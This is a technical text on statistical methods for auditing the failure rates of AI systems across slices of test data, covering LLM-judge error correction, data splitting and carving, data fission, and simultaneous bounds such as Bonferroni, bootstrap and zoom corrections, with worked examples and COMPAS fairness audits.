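Auditors often use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether each response is a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge is only a stand-in for the real criterion, and often a poor one. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every slice, the ranking of slices may still be correct, but its errors can differ between slices.

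*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test by AI safety institutes in which people checked a judge's verdicts in ten languages. They disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four other languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge had accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Few people labelled each language, so some of the variation between languages may come from the labellers.

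The choice of judge matters as well. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most responses unsafe in a category that included advice in regulated fields such as finance. An audit using that judge might report this category as its worst slice when an audit using another judge would not.

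The following invented slices show how a judge can both create and hide a worst slice:

| Slice | True failure rate | Failures the judge catches | Good responses it flags | Failure rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 90% | 2% | 12.6% |
| B | 12% | 90% | 8% | 17.8% |
| C | 18% | 60% | 2% | 12.4% |

The judge rates B as the worst slice, although it is no worse than A. C is actually the worst, but it has the lowest judged rate. More test cases wouldn't help, because they would only give more precise estimates of the wrong rates.

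If TPR is the share of failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, the judged rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Solving for p gives the correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states for failure rates:

p = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For slice C, this is (12.4 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 18%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works if the human-labelled cases contain a different share of failures from the audited ones. But the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets, so labels from slice A can't correct slice C. Applying one pair of error rates to every slice never changes the slices' ranking, because it shifts and rescales every judged rate in the same way.

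Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy varied widely between subjects. When Mistral Large graded one model's answers, TPR − FPR was 0.40 in maths but only 0.09 in biology, where 0 would mean its verdicts carried no information. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies errors in the estimates. Fiedler also found that using the same error rates for two models could reverse their ranking.

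The auditor therefore needs human labels from each slice. Suppose a judge flagged the 36 failures in the running example, and people label a random 100 of the slice's 200 cases. The judge flagged 18 of those 100. People agree with 12 of the flags and find one failure the judge missed, so the sample has 13 failures. TPR is 12/13 and FPR is 6/87, and the corrected failure rate is 13% instead of 18%. Prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo uses, can get the same result by adding the average difference between human and judge labels to the judged rate, which gives 18% + (13% − 18%) = 13%.

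The interval has to allow for the limited number of human labels. The difference between the two labels is −1 in six cases, +1 in one and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.0675. The standard error is

√[0.13 × 0.87/200 + 0.0675 × (1/100 − 1/200)] = 3.0 points

The first term would remain even if people labelled all 200 cases, and the second arises because they labelled only half. The 95% interval is about 7.1% to 18.9%, though this is a rough approximation because there are only seven disagreements. The human labels alone would give 6.4% to 19.6%, so the judge adds only a little precision.

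People have to label a random sample that includes responses the judge accepted. If they checked only the 36 flagged cases, they would remove false alarms but never find the failures the judge missed. Good overall agreement between the judge and humans doesn't replace this sample. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail data, higher agreement reduced false positives from uncorrected scores but didn't eliminate them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) similarly advises platforms to ask vendors for error rates by language and dialect, not averages. A check on ordinary prompts also doesn't show how well a judge handles a red team's prompts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven judges with reference labels in seven risk categories and found that transforming the queries increased disagreement in 45 of the 49 judge-category combinations.

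Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports a corrected result. Meeting that minimum in each of the 40 slices would take 600 labels, and the intervals would still be wide. Checking only the slice that came out worst would take fewer labels, but it would never uncover a slice like C.

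## Searching on one sample and measuring on another

An auditor can avoid the winner's curse by measuring the worst slice on a confirmation sample. The simplest way to get one is data splitting, which means setting aside part of the data before the search.

### The procedure

1. Divide the data at random into a search part and a confirmation part, keeping each cluster of related cases together.
2. Search the first part in any way at all.
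3. Write down the membership rule of the slice to be reported.
4. Apply the rule to the confirmation part, and count the members and their failures.
5. Compute an ordinary interval, such as Clopper-Pearson, from those two counts alone.

The rule that defines the slice has to be clear enough for somebody else to apply, as "medical questions in Tamil" is. If the rule is "prompts with an evasive tone", a person has to judge each case, and that person shouldn't know which cases failed.

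*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early audit tool that automated these steps. The tool looks for groups of users in which an application's output depends on a protected attribute such as race or income. On the search part, it divides users by whichever characteristic most strengthens that dependence, then divides the resulting groups again, ignoring groups with fewer than 100 members. It then tests each group on the other part, correcting for the number of groups.

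They tried it on a simulation of the office retailer Staples, whose website had offered discounts to customers living near a competitor's shop. With almost a million simulated customers, the search found 224 groups in which prices seemed to depend on income, and 100 of them held up in the confirmation part. In a census dataset on incomes, 57 of 108 groups held up. In a model that predicts hospital visits, all 33 did. Some of the groups that failed may have had real differences too small to detect.

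### Why any search is allowed

Call the search part A and the confirmation part B. Once the search is over, A has some particular value a, and the chosen slice is a particular slice k. B is independent of A, so knowing a doesn't change the probabilities for B:

P(p_S is in C_S, given A = a) = P(p_k is in C_k) ≥ 1 − α

The right-hand side is the ordinary guarantee for a slice named in advance. The inequality holds for every a, including every a that leads to the same slice k, so the interval has conditional coverage.

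This argument holds regardless of how the search works. The auditor can plot the data, follow hunches, ask a language model for suggestions and keep no record of the search. The slice doesn't have to come from a list. Neufeld and colleagues consider this freedom a main advantage of splitting over methods that correct for the selection mathematically, because those methods need an exact description of the selection rule.

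Fithian and colleagues describe splitting the data as an imitation of ordinary science, in which one experiment suggests a hypothesis and a later one tests it. Geneticists, for example, look for promising locations in the genome in one group of people and confirm them in another. The imitation fails if the two parts of the data aren't independent, and some data, such as measurements that drift over time, don't divide naturally into independent parts.

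### Held-out cases or new ones

In the running example, the auditor puts 100 of each slice's 200 cases into the search part and the other 100 into the confirmation part. Suppose that the failures in the top two slices of variant A divide as follows:

| | Search part | Confirmation part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst slice | 23 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 36 of 200 |
| Runner-up | 17 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 34 of 200 |

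The worst slice also has the most failures in the search part, so the auditor picks it and reports its result from the measurement part, 13 failures in 100 cases. The exact 95% interval is 7.1% to 21.2%. The ordinary interval from all 200 cases was 12.9% to 24.0%, which is narrower but does not account for the search.

A drop from 23% to 13% is not evidence that the system has improved. If all 40 slices had a true rate of 12%, the worst one in a search part of this size would have an observed rate of about 19% on average, and its confirmation rate would average 12%. Pooling the two parts after the confirmation would bring back the upward bias from picking the worst slice, which splitting removed.

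The interval is too wide to show whether the slice exceeds the developer's 15% limit. The auditor held back 4,000 cases, but 3,900 of them belong to slices that the report doesn't feature. The auditor would have done better to search all 8,000 cases and then collect new ones from the chosen slice alone. If 78 of 600 new cases fail, the observed rate is again 13%, but the exact interval is 10.4% to 16.0%, which is 40% as wide as before. Holding back 600 cases for every slice would have taken 24,000 cases.

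Even with 600 cases, the auditor can't tell whether this slice's rate is above or below 15%, but can rule out rates much above 16%. Targeted collection is usually better because the auditor collects only cases that bear on the reported figure, and the search can use all of the original data.

New cases aren't always available. The audit may concern past decisions, or a group so small that the auditor has already tested everyone willing to take part. New cases also have to come from the same population as the old ones. If a different contractor writes the new Tamil prompts, or the developer has updated the system, the interval is valid for the new prompts or the new system, and any change in the rate may have nothing to do with selection.

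An auditor who wants to confirm several slices can rank them by their search results and test them in that order on the confirmation cases, each at the 5% level, stopping at the first slice not shown to exceed the limit. The auditor can wrongly flag a slice only if the test errs on the first slice in the order that is actually within the limit, so the chance of any wrong finding is at most 5%. Goeman and Solari recommend continuing until a test fails, because stopping after a short list gives up further findings for no benefit. In the running example, the auditor stops at the first slice, since 13 failures in 100 cases can't show that the rate exceeds 15%.

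### How much to search with

If the auditor can't collect new cases, a larger search part makes the search more likely to find the worst slice but leaves fewer cases for measuring it. Suppose one slice has a true failure rate of 20% and the other 39 have 12%. The table shows how often the 20% slice comes out worst in the search part, and the confidence interval for that slice if 20% of its confirmation cases fail. The probabilities of coming out worst are from exact binomial calculations, with ties broken at random.

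| Search cases per slice | Confirmation cases per slice | Chance of picking the 20% slice | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 32% | 13.9% to 27.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 54% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 150 | 50 | 71% | 10.0% to 33.7% |

With all 200 cases in the search, the chance would be 82%. When the search picks one of the other slices, the interval is still valid, but for a slice with a 12% failure rate. The report then makes the system look better than it is, and the auditor can't tell that the search picked the wrong slice. An even split is a reasonable default for a fixed set of data. Giving the search a larger share makes sense when there are many slices, or when the auditor mainly wants to know where to look.

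Neufeld and colleagues ran a similar comparison for slices built by an algorithm. They gave the algorithm 50%, 75% or 90% of 200 observations to search. With larger shares, it recovered the true groups better, but the intervals were wider. Some of the groups it found had no members among the observations left for confirmation, so their intervals were infinitely wide. For a failure rate, the equivalent is an interval from 0% to 100%.

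A rare slice may have too few members in the confirmation part to give a narrow interval. If a slice has 12 members and 6 of them are in the confirmation part, finding no failures among those 6 gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing each foreseeable slice evenly between the parts instead of leaving its share to chance. The auditor may also count a slice's members in the confirmation part before fixing the rule, and merge the slice with a neighbouring one if there are too few, as long as nobody has looked at which of them failed. If these steps aren't enough, the auditor has to collect more cases or publish the wide interval.

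### How the bias gets back in

An auditor who is unhappy with the 13% could keep splitting the data again with different random seeds. Each split has at most a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. With ten splits, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%, and an auditor who reports the worst of the ten will report that one. If all slices had a true rate of 12% and the ten splits gave independent results, the highest confirmation rate would average about 17%. Real splits share many of their cases, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The auditor should record the seed beforehand and split once. Methods exist for combining many splits properly, but Goeman and Solari note that the guarantee these methods provide is only unconditional.

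Duplicates also carry luck from one part to the other. In the example with equal rates of 12%, the search result for the worst slice is about 7 points too high. If 30% of that slice's confirmation cases are copies of its search cases, about 2 of those points reappear in the confirmation result. Paraphrases and translations of the same question do similar damage, so the auditor should look for them before dividing the data. (A judge that is too harsh on one language will be too harsh in both parts. Splitting removes luck, but leaves that kind of error untouched.)

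Switching slices or editing the membership rule after seeing the confirmation results also brings back selection bias. In the confirmation part, the runner-up has 17 failures and the chosen slice only 13, so reporting the runner-up instead would again mean picking the higher of two noisy numbers. Narrowing the rule from "questions in Tamil" to "medical questions in Tamil" because most of the confirmation failures were medical has the same effect. A revised rule may well describe the problem better, but it needs another fresh sample.

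A confirmation sample also loses its independence once its results influence the next question. To guard against this, Tramèr and colleagues designed FairTest so that the user must state at the start how many rounds of investigation to allow, and the software sets aside a separate test set for each. More rounds therefore mean smaller test sets. In the Staples simulation, the number of groups found fell from 224 with one round to 168 with two and 125 with three, although the most affected group stayed the same. Similarly, if a developer studies the confirmation failures and fixes the system, those cases can no longer show how well the fix works on other cases.

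### Using what the search left over

Splitting the sample is valid but discards some useful evidence. In the running example, the auditor chose the slice because it had 23 failures in the search sample and the runner-up had 17, but 18 would have been enough for it to be chosen. The discarded evidence is how far the count exceeded 17, which tells the auditor more about the slice's failure rate.

Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which discards only the fact that the slice was selected. They show that, under general conditions, plain splitting gives inadmissible tests, meaning that another test with the same error guarantee is at least as likely to detect a real effect in every situation and more likely in some.

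Carving works as follows in the running example. X₁ is the slice's failure count in the search part and X₂ its count in the confirmation part. The auditor treats the other slices' search results as fixed and finds the two rates that satisfy

P(X₁ + X₂ ≥ 36, given X₁ ≥ 18) = 2.5% at the lower end

P(X₁ + X₂ ≤ 36, given X₁ ≥ 18) = 2.5% at the upper end

These are the Clopper-Pearson equations for all 200 cases, restricted to audits in which the slice beats the runner-up in the search part.

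| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All 200 cases, ignoring the search | 12.9% to 24.0% |
| Confirmation part only | 7.1% to 21.2% |
| Carving | 10.0% to 23.0% |

The carved interval is only slightly narrower than the one from splitting, but its lower end is almost 3 points higher, which matters for a finding of harm. The gain depends on how far the selected slice led the runner-up in search failures. If the runner-up had 22, the condition would be X₁ ≥ 23, and the search data would add little information.

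Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, point out that carving requires the analyst to fix the selection rule at the outset, so the analyst cannot plot the data first and follow whatever looks odd. The calculation also has to be feasible for that rule. Here the calculation takes a few lines of code, but Neufeld and colleagues say that general software for carving is not readily available.

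There is a simpler version for an auditor who follows up a slice only if its p-value in the search part is below a threshold t, chosen in advance. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, divides the search p-value by t to correct for the selection and then combines it with the p-value from the fresh data by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging independent tests. At the 5% level, the combined result is significant if

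(p_search / t) × p_confirm ≤ 0.0087

With t = 0.05, a search p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.02. Multiplying it by a confirmation p-value of 0.2, which is not significant by itself, gives a product of 0.004, which is significant. Sood applied this method to 92 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated, treating publication at p < 0.05 as the selection. The repeat studies alone gave 34 significant findings, and combining them with the corrected original studies gave 47. This assumes that the threshold fully describes the selection. The corrected original studies alone gave 39 significant findings, more than the repeats, and Sood suggests that the original selection may have been harsher than the correction allows for.

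### Splitting a single number

Sometimes an auditor has no cases to divide, only a table with an observed rate and a standard error for each slice. It's still possible to split each rate in two by adding random noise. Suppose X follows a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and a known standard error σ. A computer draws a number Z from a bell curve with mean 0 and the same standard error, and the auditor calculates

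f = X + τZ, for the search

g = X − Z/τ, for the interval

Both f and g have mean μ. Their covariance is σ² − (τ × 1/τ)σ² = 0, and for bell-curve variables like these, zero covariance means independence. τ sets the share of the information used for the search, which is 1/(1 + τ²). With τ = 1, each piece has a variance of 2σ², as if the auditor had halved the sample, and the worst slice's standard error rises from 2.7 points to 3.8 in each piece. The auditor draws a separate Z for every slice, picks the slice with the highest f and puts an ordinary interval around its g.

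Leiner and colleagues call this data fission. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) presents a rescaled version of the same calculation under the name data thinning. That term now usually means that the two pieces are independent, while fission also covers dependent pieces. The calculation requires a known σ and an exactly normal distribution, so its guarantee is only approximate for failure rates.

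Counts can be split without the approximation. If a table gives 36 failures in 200 independent cases, the auditor can label 36 of 200 imaginary cards as failures, shuffle them and deal two piles of 100. The two failure counts are independent and binomial, exactly as if the auditor had split the real cases. This method can split a published table, but an auditor who has the cases gains nothing from it. It also fails if the cases are clustered, because the total is then not binomial.

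A single yes-or-no outcome can't be thinned. Suppose a case fails with probability θ, and two independent pieces together reveal whether it failed. Each possible pair of values for the pieces then corresponds to either a failure, with probability a constant times θ, or a success, with probability a constant times 1 − θ. Because the pieces are independent, the pair's probability is also the product of the two pieces' own probabilities, each of which is constant or linear in θ. If both changed with θ, the product would contain θ², which neither form allows. One piece's probabilities must therefore be constant, so that piece contains no information about the failure rate.

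Fission is still possible if the pieces are allowed to be dependent. Leiner and colleagues flip each outcome with a known probability ε, search the flipped outcomes, and then use the real outcomes for inference. With ε = 0.2 and a true failure rate of 12%, 35% of the cases marked as failures are real failures, compared with 3% of the cases marked as successes. A slice chosen for its many marked failures therefore tends to have too many real failures, so its raw failure rate is still biased. The interval must be calculated from the probability of a real failure given each case's mark.

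Leiner and colleagues' original analysis ignored the dependence between the real and the flipped outcomes. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, repeated it on 2,000 simulated datasets in which none of 50 attributes affected the outcome, and found that it didn't control false positives. Their correction adds log((1 − ε)/ε) to a case's log-odds of failure if its flipped outcome is a failure, and subtracts the same amount if it isn't. Standard logistic regression software then gives valid results. In a second simulation with three real effects, coverage with the correction was 94% to 95%.

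Flipping is attractive for an audit because every case contributes to both the search and the interval, so a slice with 12 members keeps all 12 in each. But the noise makes the search less accurate, and 12 cases are still very little evidence. An auditor who can collect more cases should do that instead.

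## Bounds that cover every slice on a fixed list

An auditor who can't set aside cases for a confirmation sample can use all of them both to find the worst slice and to compute its interval. To do this, the auditor widens the intervals for all 40 slices until they are likely to all contain the true values at once. Whichever slice is reported, its interval is then at least as likely to contain the true value.

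### Why the choice of slice stops mattering

As before, p_k is the true rate of slice k, C_k is its interval and S is the reported slice. The reported interval can miss only if at least one interval on the list misses:

P(p_S is not in C_S) ≤ P(p_k is not in C_k for at least one k) ≤ α

Zrnic and Fithian (2022) point out in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* that the middle term doesn't depend on how anyone picked S. The auditor therefore doesn't have to describe the selection rule, or even have one. However, the bound gives only unconditional coverage.

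Intervals protect against every selection rule only if they have simultaneous coverage, meaning that they all contain their true values at once with the stated probability. In *Post-selection inference for network structure*, Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie (2026) consider a rule that picks a slice whose interval misses the true value whenever there is one. Under that rule, the reported interval is right only when all the intervals are right. Narrower intervals therefore require an assumption about how the slice is selected.

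### Bonferroni

The simplest way to get simultaneous coverage is to give each slice an equal share of the 5% error. With 40 slices, each interval may miss with a probability of 0.125%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the total stays within 5% even if the slices overlap. The critical value, which is the number of standard errors on each side, rises from 1.96 to 3.23:

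18% ± 3.23 × 2.7 points = 9.2% to 26.8%

This interval is 65% wider than the ordinary one. It is the same in variants A and B because it uses only the slice's own count and the length of the list.

Longer lists cost less than one might expect:

| Slices on the list | Critical value | Interval for 36 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 12.7% to 23.3% |
| 10 | 2.81 | 10.4% to 25.6% |
| 40 | 3.23 | 9.2% to 26.8% |
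| 738 (as in the persona audit) | 3.98 | 7.2% to 28.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 3.2% to 32.8% |

These figures rely on the bell curve far from its centre, where it fits badly. The Clopper-Pearson method, with 0.0625% on each side, gives 10.3% to 28.1% for 40 slices. The choice of method matters even more for slices that look good. If all 40 slices have a true rate of 12%, the bell-curve interval for any slice with 12 or fewer failures ends below that rate, and about 13% of audits contain such a slice. All 40 intervals contain the true rate in only about 86% of audits, instead of 95%. The worst slice's interval is almost never among the wrong ones, but the best slice's interval could mislead someone who quotes it. Clopper-Pearson intervals don't have this problem.

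Simultaneous intervals also bound the ratio of the worst slice's failure rate to the best slice's, even though the auditor selects both slices from the results. Suppose the best slice has 14 failures in 200, or 7%, with an exact interval of 2.5% to 14.7%. The observed ratio is then 2.6. The worst slice's interval is 10.3% to 28.1%, so if all 40 intervals contain their true rates, the true ratio lies between 10.3/14.7 and 28.1/2.5, or about 0.7 and 11. The two slices could therefore have the same true failure rate.

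An auditor who will report only the worst slice can use a narrower interval. That slice's observed rate tends to be too high, so the two ends don't need equal widening. Zrnic and Fithian describe earlier work that corrects only the end affected by this bias. When the slices are of equal size, the reported slice has the largest upper end on the list, and that end needs no correction, for the same reason that a claim of adequacy needs none. The auditor can therefore allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and divide the other 2.5% among the 40 lower ends, which gives an exact interval of 10.3% to 24.0%. This interval isn't valid for a slice that a reader picks from the table for some other reason.

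### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible case, in which no two intervals ever miss in the same audit. A bootstrap can estimate how often they miss together:

1. Redraw 8,000 cases at random from the whole dataset, allowing repeats and keeping clusters together.
2. For each slice, subtract the observed rate from the redrawn rate and divide by the standard error.
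3. Record the largest of the 40 results, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value.

The simple bootstrap that failed for Lum and colleagues treated the observed differences between groups as real. The bootstrap here compares each redrawn rate only with the same slice's observed rate, so it leaves those differences out.

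This gains almost nothing when the slices are separate. For 40 independent slices, setting (1 − δ)^40 = 0.95, where δ is the chance that one interval misses, gives a critical value of 3.22 instead of 3.23.

The gain can be large when slices overlap, as "women", "women over 60" and "Tamil speakers" do. If two slices of the same size share half their cases, their errors have a correlation of about 0.5. In an extreme case, the 40 rules might define only ten different sets of cases, with four rules for each. Bonferroni would still use 3.23, while the bootstrap would use about 2.80, giving an interval of 10.4% to 25.6%. Separate slices can also have correlated errors, for example if each contains a translation of the same hard question. Redrawing whole clusters accounts for this.

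The same idea works for choosing among models. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2025) describes a method that selects promising models on the evaluation data and corrects for taking the maximum, instead of holding back another sample for the final model. In simulations, the lower bounds reliably reached nominal coverage.

### Groups of unequal size

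Dividing by standard errors works badly for tiny groups, whose standard errors are themselves unreliable. John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès deal with this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. If the target is the overall failure rate, their estimate of group G's disparity ε(G) is

ε̂(G) = observed failure rate in G − observed failure rate overall

A naive bootstrap would estimate the 95th percentile of the largest error, ε̂(G) − ε(G), across all groups and subtract it from every estimate to get lower bounds. This method fails for small groups. A group with a single member is missing from 37% of the redrawn datasets, and in the rest its failure rate is the same as in the original data, either 0% or 100%, so the bootstrap can't measure its uncertainty. Even if it could, every group would get the same correction, set by the noisiest group.

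Cherian and Candès therefore weight the errors by group size. P(G) is the group's share of the data, and P*(G) and ε*(G) are its share and its disparity in a redrawn dataset. Each round of the bootstrap records

t = the largest value, over all G, of P(G) × P*(G) × [ε*(G) − ε̂(G)]

If t* is the 95th percentile of these values, the lower bound for each group is

ε̂(G) − t*/P(G)²

The weights stop tiny groups from dominating the maximum. But dividing by P(G)² makes the correction 100 times as large for a group one-tenth the size, while an ordinary interval would be only about three times as wide. As a result, the bounds are useful only for the largest groups.

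The solution is to divide each weighted error by a scale factor s(G) before taking the maximum. The bound becomes

ε̂(G) − t* × s(G)/P(G)², where s(G) = max(P(G), p_min)^(3/2) × σ

Here σ can depend on the group's own standard deviation, but at the recommended setting it is the standard deviation across the whole dataset. For groups above the minimum share p_min, which was 1% in the examples, the powers of P(G) combine to 1/√P(G), so the correction changes with group size as it would in an ordinary interval. Groups below the minimum get extra width, and the very largest groups get somewhat wider bounds than before.

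The list of groups can be infinite if it has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of data points from which the groups on the list can pick out every possible subset. For example, the list of all age ranges of the form "between a and b" is infinite but has a VC dimension of 2. For two people of different ages, there are ranges that contain both, only the younger, only the older, and neither. For three people, no range contains the youngest and the oldest but not the middle one. Rectangles, such as ranges of age and income together, also qualify. The list of all possible subsets of people doesn't qualify, because one of those subsets consists of exactly the people for whom the system failed.

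When the condition holds and the metric is bounded, as a yes-or-no failure is, simultaneous coverage approaches the nominal level as the dataset grows. Searching an infinite list for the maximum is usually impractical, so Cherian and Candès used a grid of 1,275 ranges in their simulations. They aimed for 90% coverage and ran 200 trials for each sample size:

| Simultaneous coverage | 100 cases | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
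|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of a regression model, basic bound | 84% | 83% | 86% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Errors of a regression model, rescaled bound | 84% | 81% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88% |
| Coverage of prediction intervals, rescaled bound | 81.5% | 87% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 91% |

With 200 trials, a result within about 4 points of 90% could be due to chance, so the figures for 1,600 cases are consistent with the theory, but most of those for 100 to 400 cases are not. An auditor with a few hundred cases could have an error rate of nearly 20% instead of 10%. But rescaling made the bounds far more useful. With 400 cases and the looser of two error limits, the rescaled bound identified 43% of the ranges that truly met the limit, compared with 15% for the basic bound.

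### Certifying groups and flagging them

An audit can certify a group, by showing that the system works well enough for it, or flag the group as harmed. Cherian and Candès use simultaneous coverage for certification and the weaker false discovery rate for flagging, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. Certifying groups one by one needs a correction because each certificate is another chance of error. The single claim that no slice exceeds the limit doesn't need one.

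They applied both methods to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores and two-year outcomes of 6,781 people. The flagging audit looked for intersections of race, sex and age in which the false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive is a person the tool rated high-risk who did not reoffend. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the audit flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group under 25. The text gives 48 groups for this audit, but a figure caption gives 58.

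The certification audit used a different metric, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended, which COMPAS's developer had used to defend the tool. With 90% confidence, the share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Simultaneous 90% intervals for 58 groups supported the developer's claim of equal accuracy for several Black subgroups, but not all. The two audits are compatible because a tool can have a higher false positive rate for a group and still be right more often when it rates a member of that group high-risk.

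For flagging, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times α/m, and flags every slice up to that point. If the limit in the running example were 10% instead of 15%, the exact p-values in variant A would be 0.0004 for the worst slice and 0.0015 for the runner-up. Bonferroni at 5% compares both with 0.05/40 = 0.00125 and flags only the worst slice. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% compares the runner-up's p-value with 2 × 0.00125 = 0.0025 and flags both.

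If the target is known in advance, the procedure is valid in large samples for groups that don't overlap, and also for overlapping groups if the metric is yes-or-no. Cherian and Candès expect it to work with an estimated target too. In 1,000 trials on census data with 89 groups, the average share of flags that were false never exceeded 4.5%, below the limit of 10%.

### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a calculation. They start from a candidate set of true disparities, one for each group. They then look for weights w_i on the n cases, as equal as possible, that would make the weighted data match the candidate exactly. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible the candidate. They measure this by

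−2 × Σ log(n × w_i)

which is zero when all weights are equal. For the true disparities of m groups in a large sample, this quantity follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so a standard table gives the cutoff.

In simulations with two to ten separate groups and 2,000 to 8,000 cases, nominal 95% regions contained the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time. Regions from the basic bootstrap of Cherian and Candès did so 89.4% to 93.3% of the time, though the comparison left out the rescaled version. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the simulation took about two seconds for a variant that measures inequality by squared distance, compared with 50 minutes for the bootstrap. The variant's coverage dropped to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 cases.

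The method is less attractive for reporting a single slice from a long list. Its region covers all disparities jointly, so a point in the region can differ from the estimates almost entirely in one slice. For 40 slices, the chi-square cutoff is 55.8, and its square root is 7.5. The worst slice's true rate could therefore be about 7.5 standard errors (20 points) from 18% and still fall within the region, compared with 3.23 standard errors for Bonferroni. An auditor could instead compute a separate empirical-likelihood interval for each slice and apply Bonferroni.

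Tang and colleagues also use "certificate" in a weaker sense. They certify a model as fair if the test fails to reject zero disparity in every group, so almost any model would pass a small enough audit.

Their own analysis of COMPAS shows why the target needs care. Using 2,174 people rated high-risk, they estimated with 95% confidence that the share who reoffended was 1.8 to 5.8 points higher for Black than for white defendants. This interval looks too narrow. In a sample this size, the difference between two shares of around 60% has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, so the interval should extend at least 4 points each way and would include zero. The method treats the white defendants' estimated share as exact, although its uncertainty is substantial.

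### Correcting less when few slices compete

Bonferroni corrects for all 40 slices even if 39 of them had no chance of coming out worst. Locally simultaneous inference, which Zrnic and Fithian introduced in 2022, uses a small part of the 5% error allowance to rule out such slices and the rest for a simultaneous correction over those that remain. A slice remains if its observed rate is within four simultaneous margins of the worst slice's observed rate. Two of the margins allow for error in estimating the two slices' true rates, and the other two allow for the chance variation that could have reversed their order in another audit.

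If the auditor allots a 0.5% error probability to this step, each margin is 3.84 standard errors, so a slice drops out only if it is more than 15.3 standard errors below the worst slice. In the running example, that is about 42 percentage points. The worst slice's rate is only 18%, so no slice can drop out, and the auditor must apply the Bonferroni correction to the full list.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the later "zoom" correction, which doesn't split the allowed 5% chance of error. It checks every possible set of true rates with a test that tolerates large estimation errors in slices whose rates are far below the highest. This leaves nearly all of the 5% for slices with rates close to the highest. The interval for the worst slice contains every value for that slice that appears in a set the test accepts. Unlike the hybrid interval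 of Andrews and colleagues, it doesn't require the estimates to follow a bell curve.

There is a simple formula for the result. Let Δ_j be the gap between the worst slice and slice j, in standard errors, and let T(r) be the probability of an error larger than r standard errors in either direction. The lower end is r standard errors below the observed rate, where r solves

Σ_j T(max{r, (Δ_j − r)/3}) = α

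A close competitor adds T(r) to the sum, as it would under Bonferroni, while a distant one adds almost nothing. The upper end of the interval uses (Δ_j + r)/3 and is never further from the observed rate than the lower end is.

Suppose one slice fails in 60% of its 200 cases and each of the other 39 slices fails in 10%. The 50-point gap is 14.4 standard errors if we use the worst slice's standard error of 3.5 points for every slice.

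| Method | Interval for the 60% slice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| Bonferroni | 48.8% to 71.2% |
| Locally simultaneous, with 0.5% for ruling out slices | 48.8% to 71.2% |
| Zoom | 53.2% to 66.8% |

Here the zoom correction barely widens the interval. But its lower end differs from Bonferroni's only if at least one slice is more than four Bonferroni margins below the worst, which is 12.9 standard errors for a list of 40. In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, the ordinary interval already had nearly the right coverage at a lead of 7. In the running example, four margins would be 35 points, so the lower end stays at 9.2% in both variants. The upper end would move only with a gap of two margins, or 17.5 points, which would require a slice with no failures.

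The zoom interval also covers the highest true rate of any slice. The method can also list the slices that might truly be the worst, which are those whose observed rates are within two lower margins of the highest. In the running example, the list would include every slice with at least one failure.

### Slices added after seeing the data

All these guarantees require the reported slice to be on a list that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose the worst slice is "questions in Tamil". The auditor notices that 8 of the 20 medical questions in that slice failed and adds "medical questions in Tamil" as a 41st slice. The ordinary exact interval for 8 failures in 20 starts at 19.1%, above the developer's 15% limit.

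Dividing the 5% by 41 would move the lower end to 10.6%, but this isn't enough, because with different data the auditor might have added another slice instead, such as legal questions in Bengali. The list has to include every slice that the auditor might have added. If that means splitting each of the 40 slices by ten topics, the list has 440 slices, including the original 40, and the interval starts at 7.5%. An auditor should therefore write down a generous list before looking at the data. Extra entries widen the interval, but that is a small problem compared with adding a slice that no correction covers.

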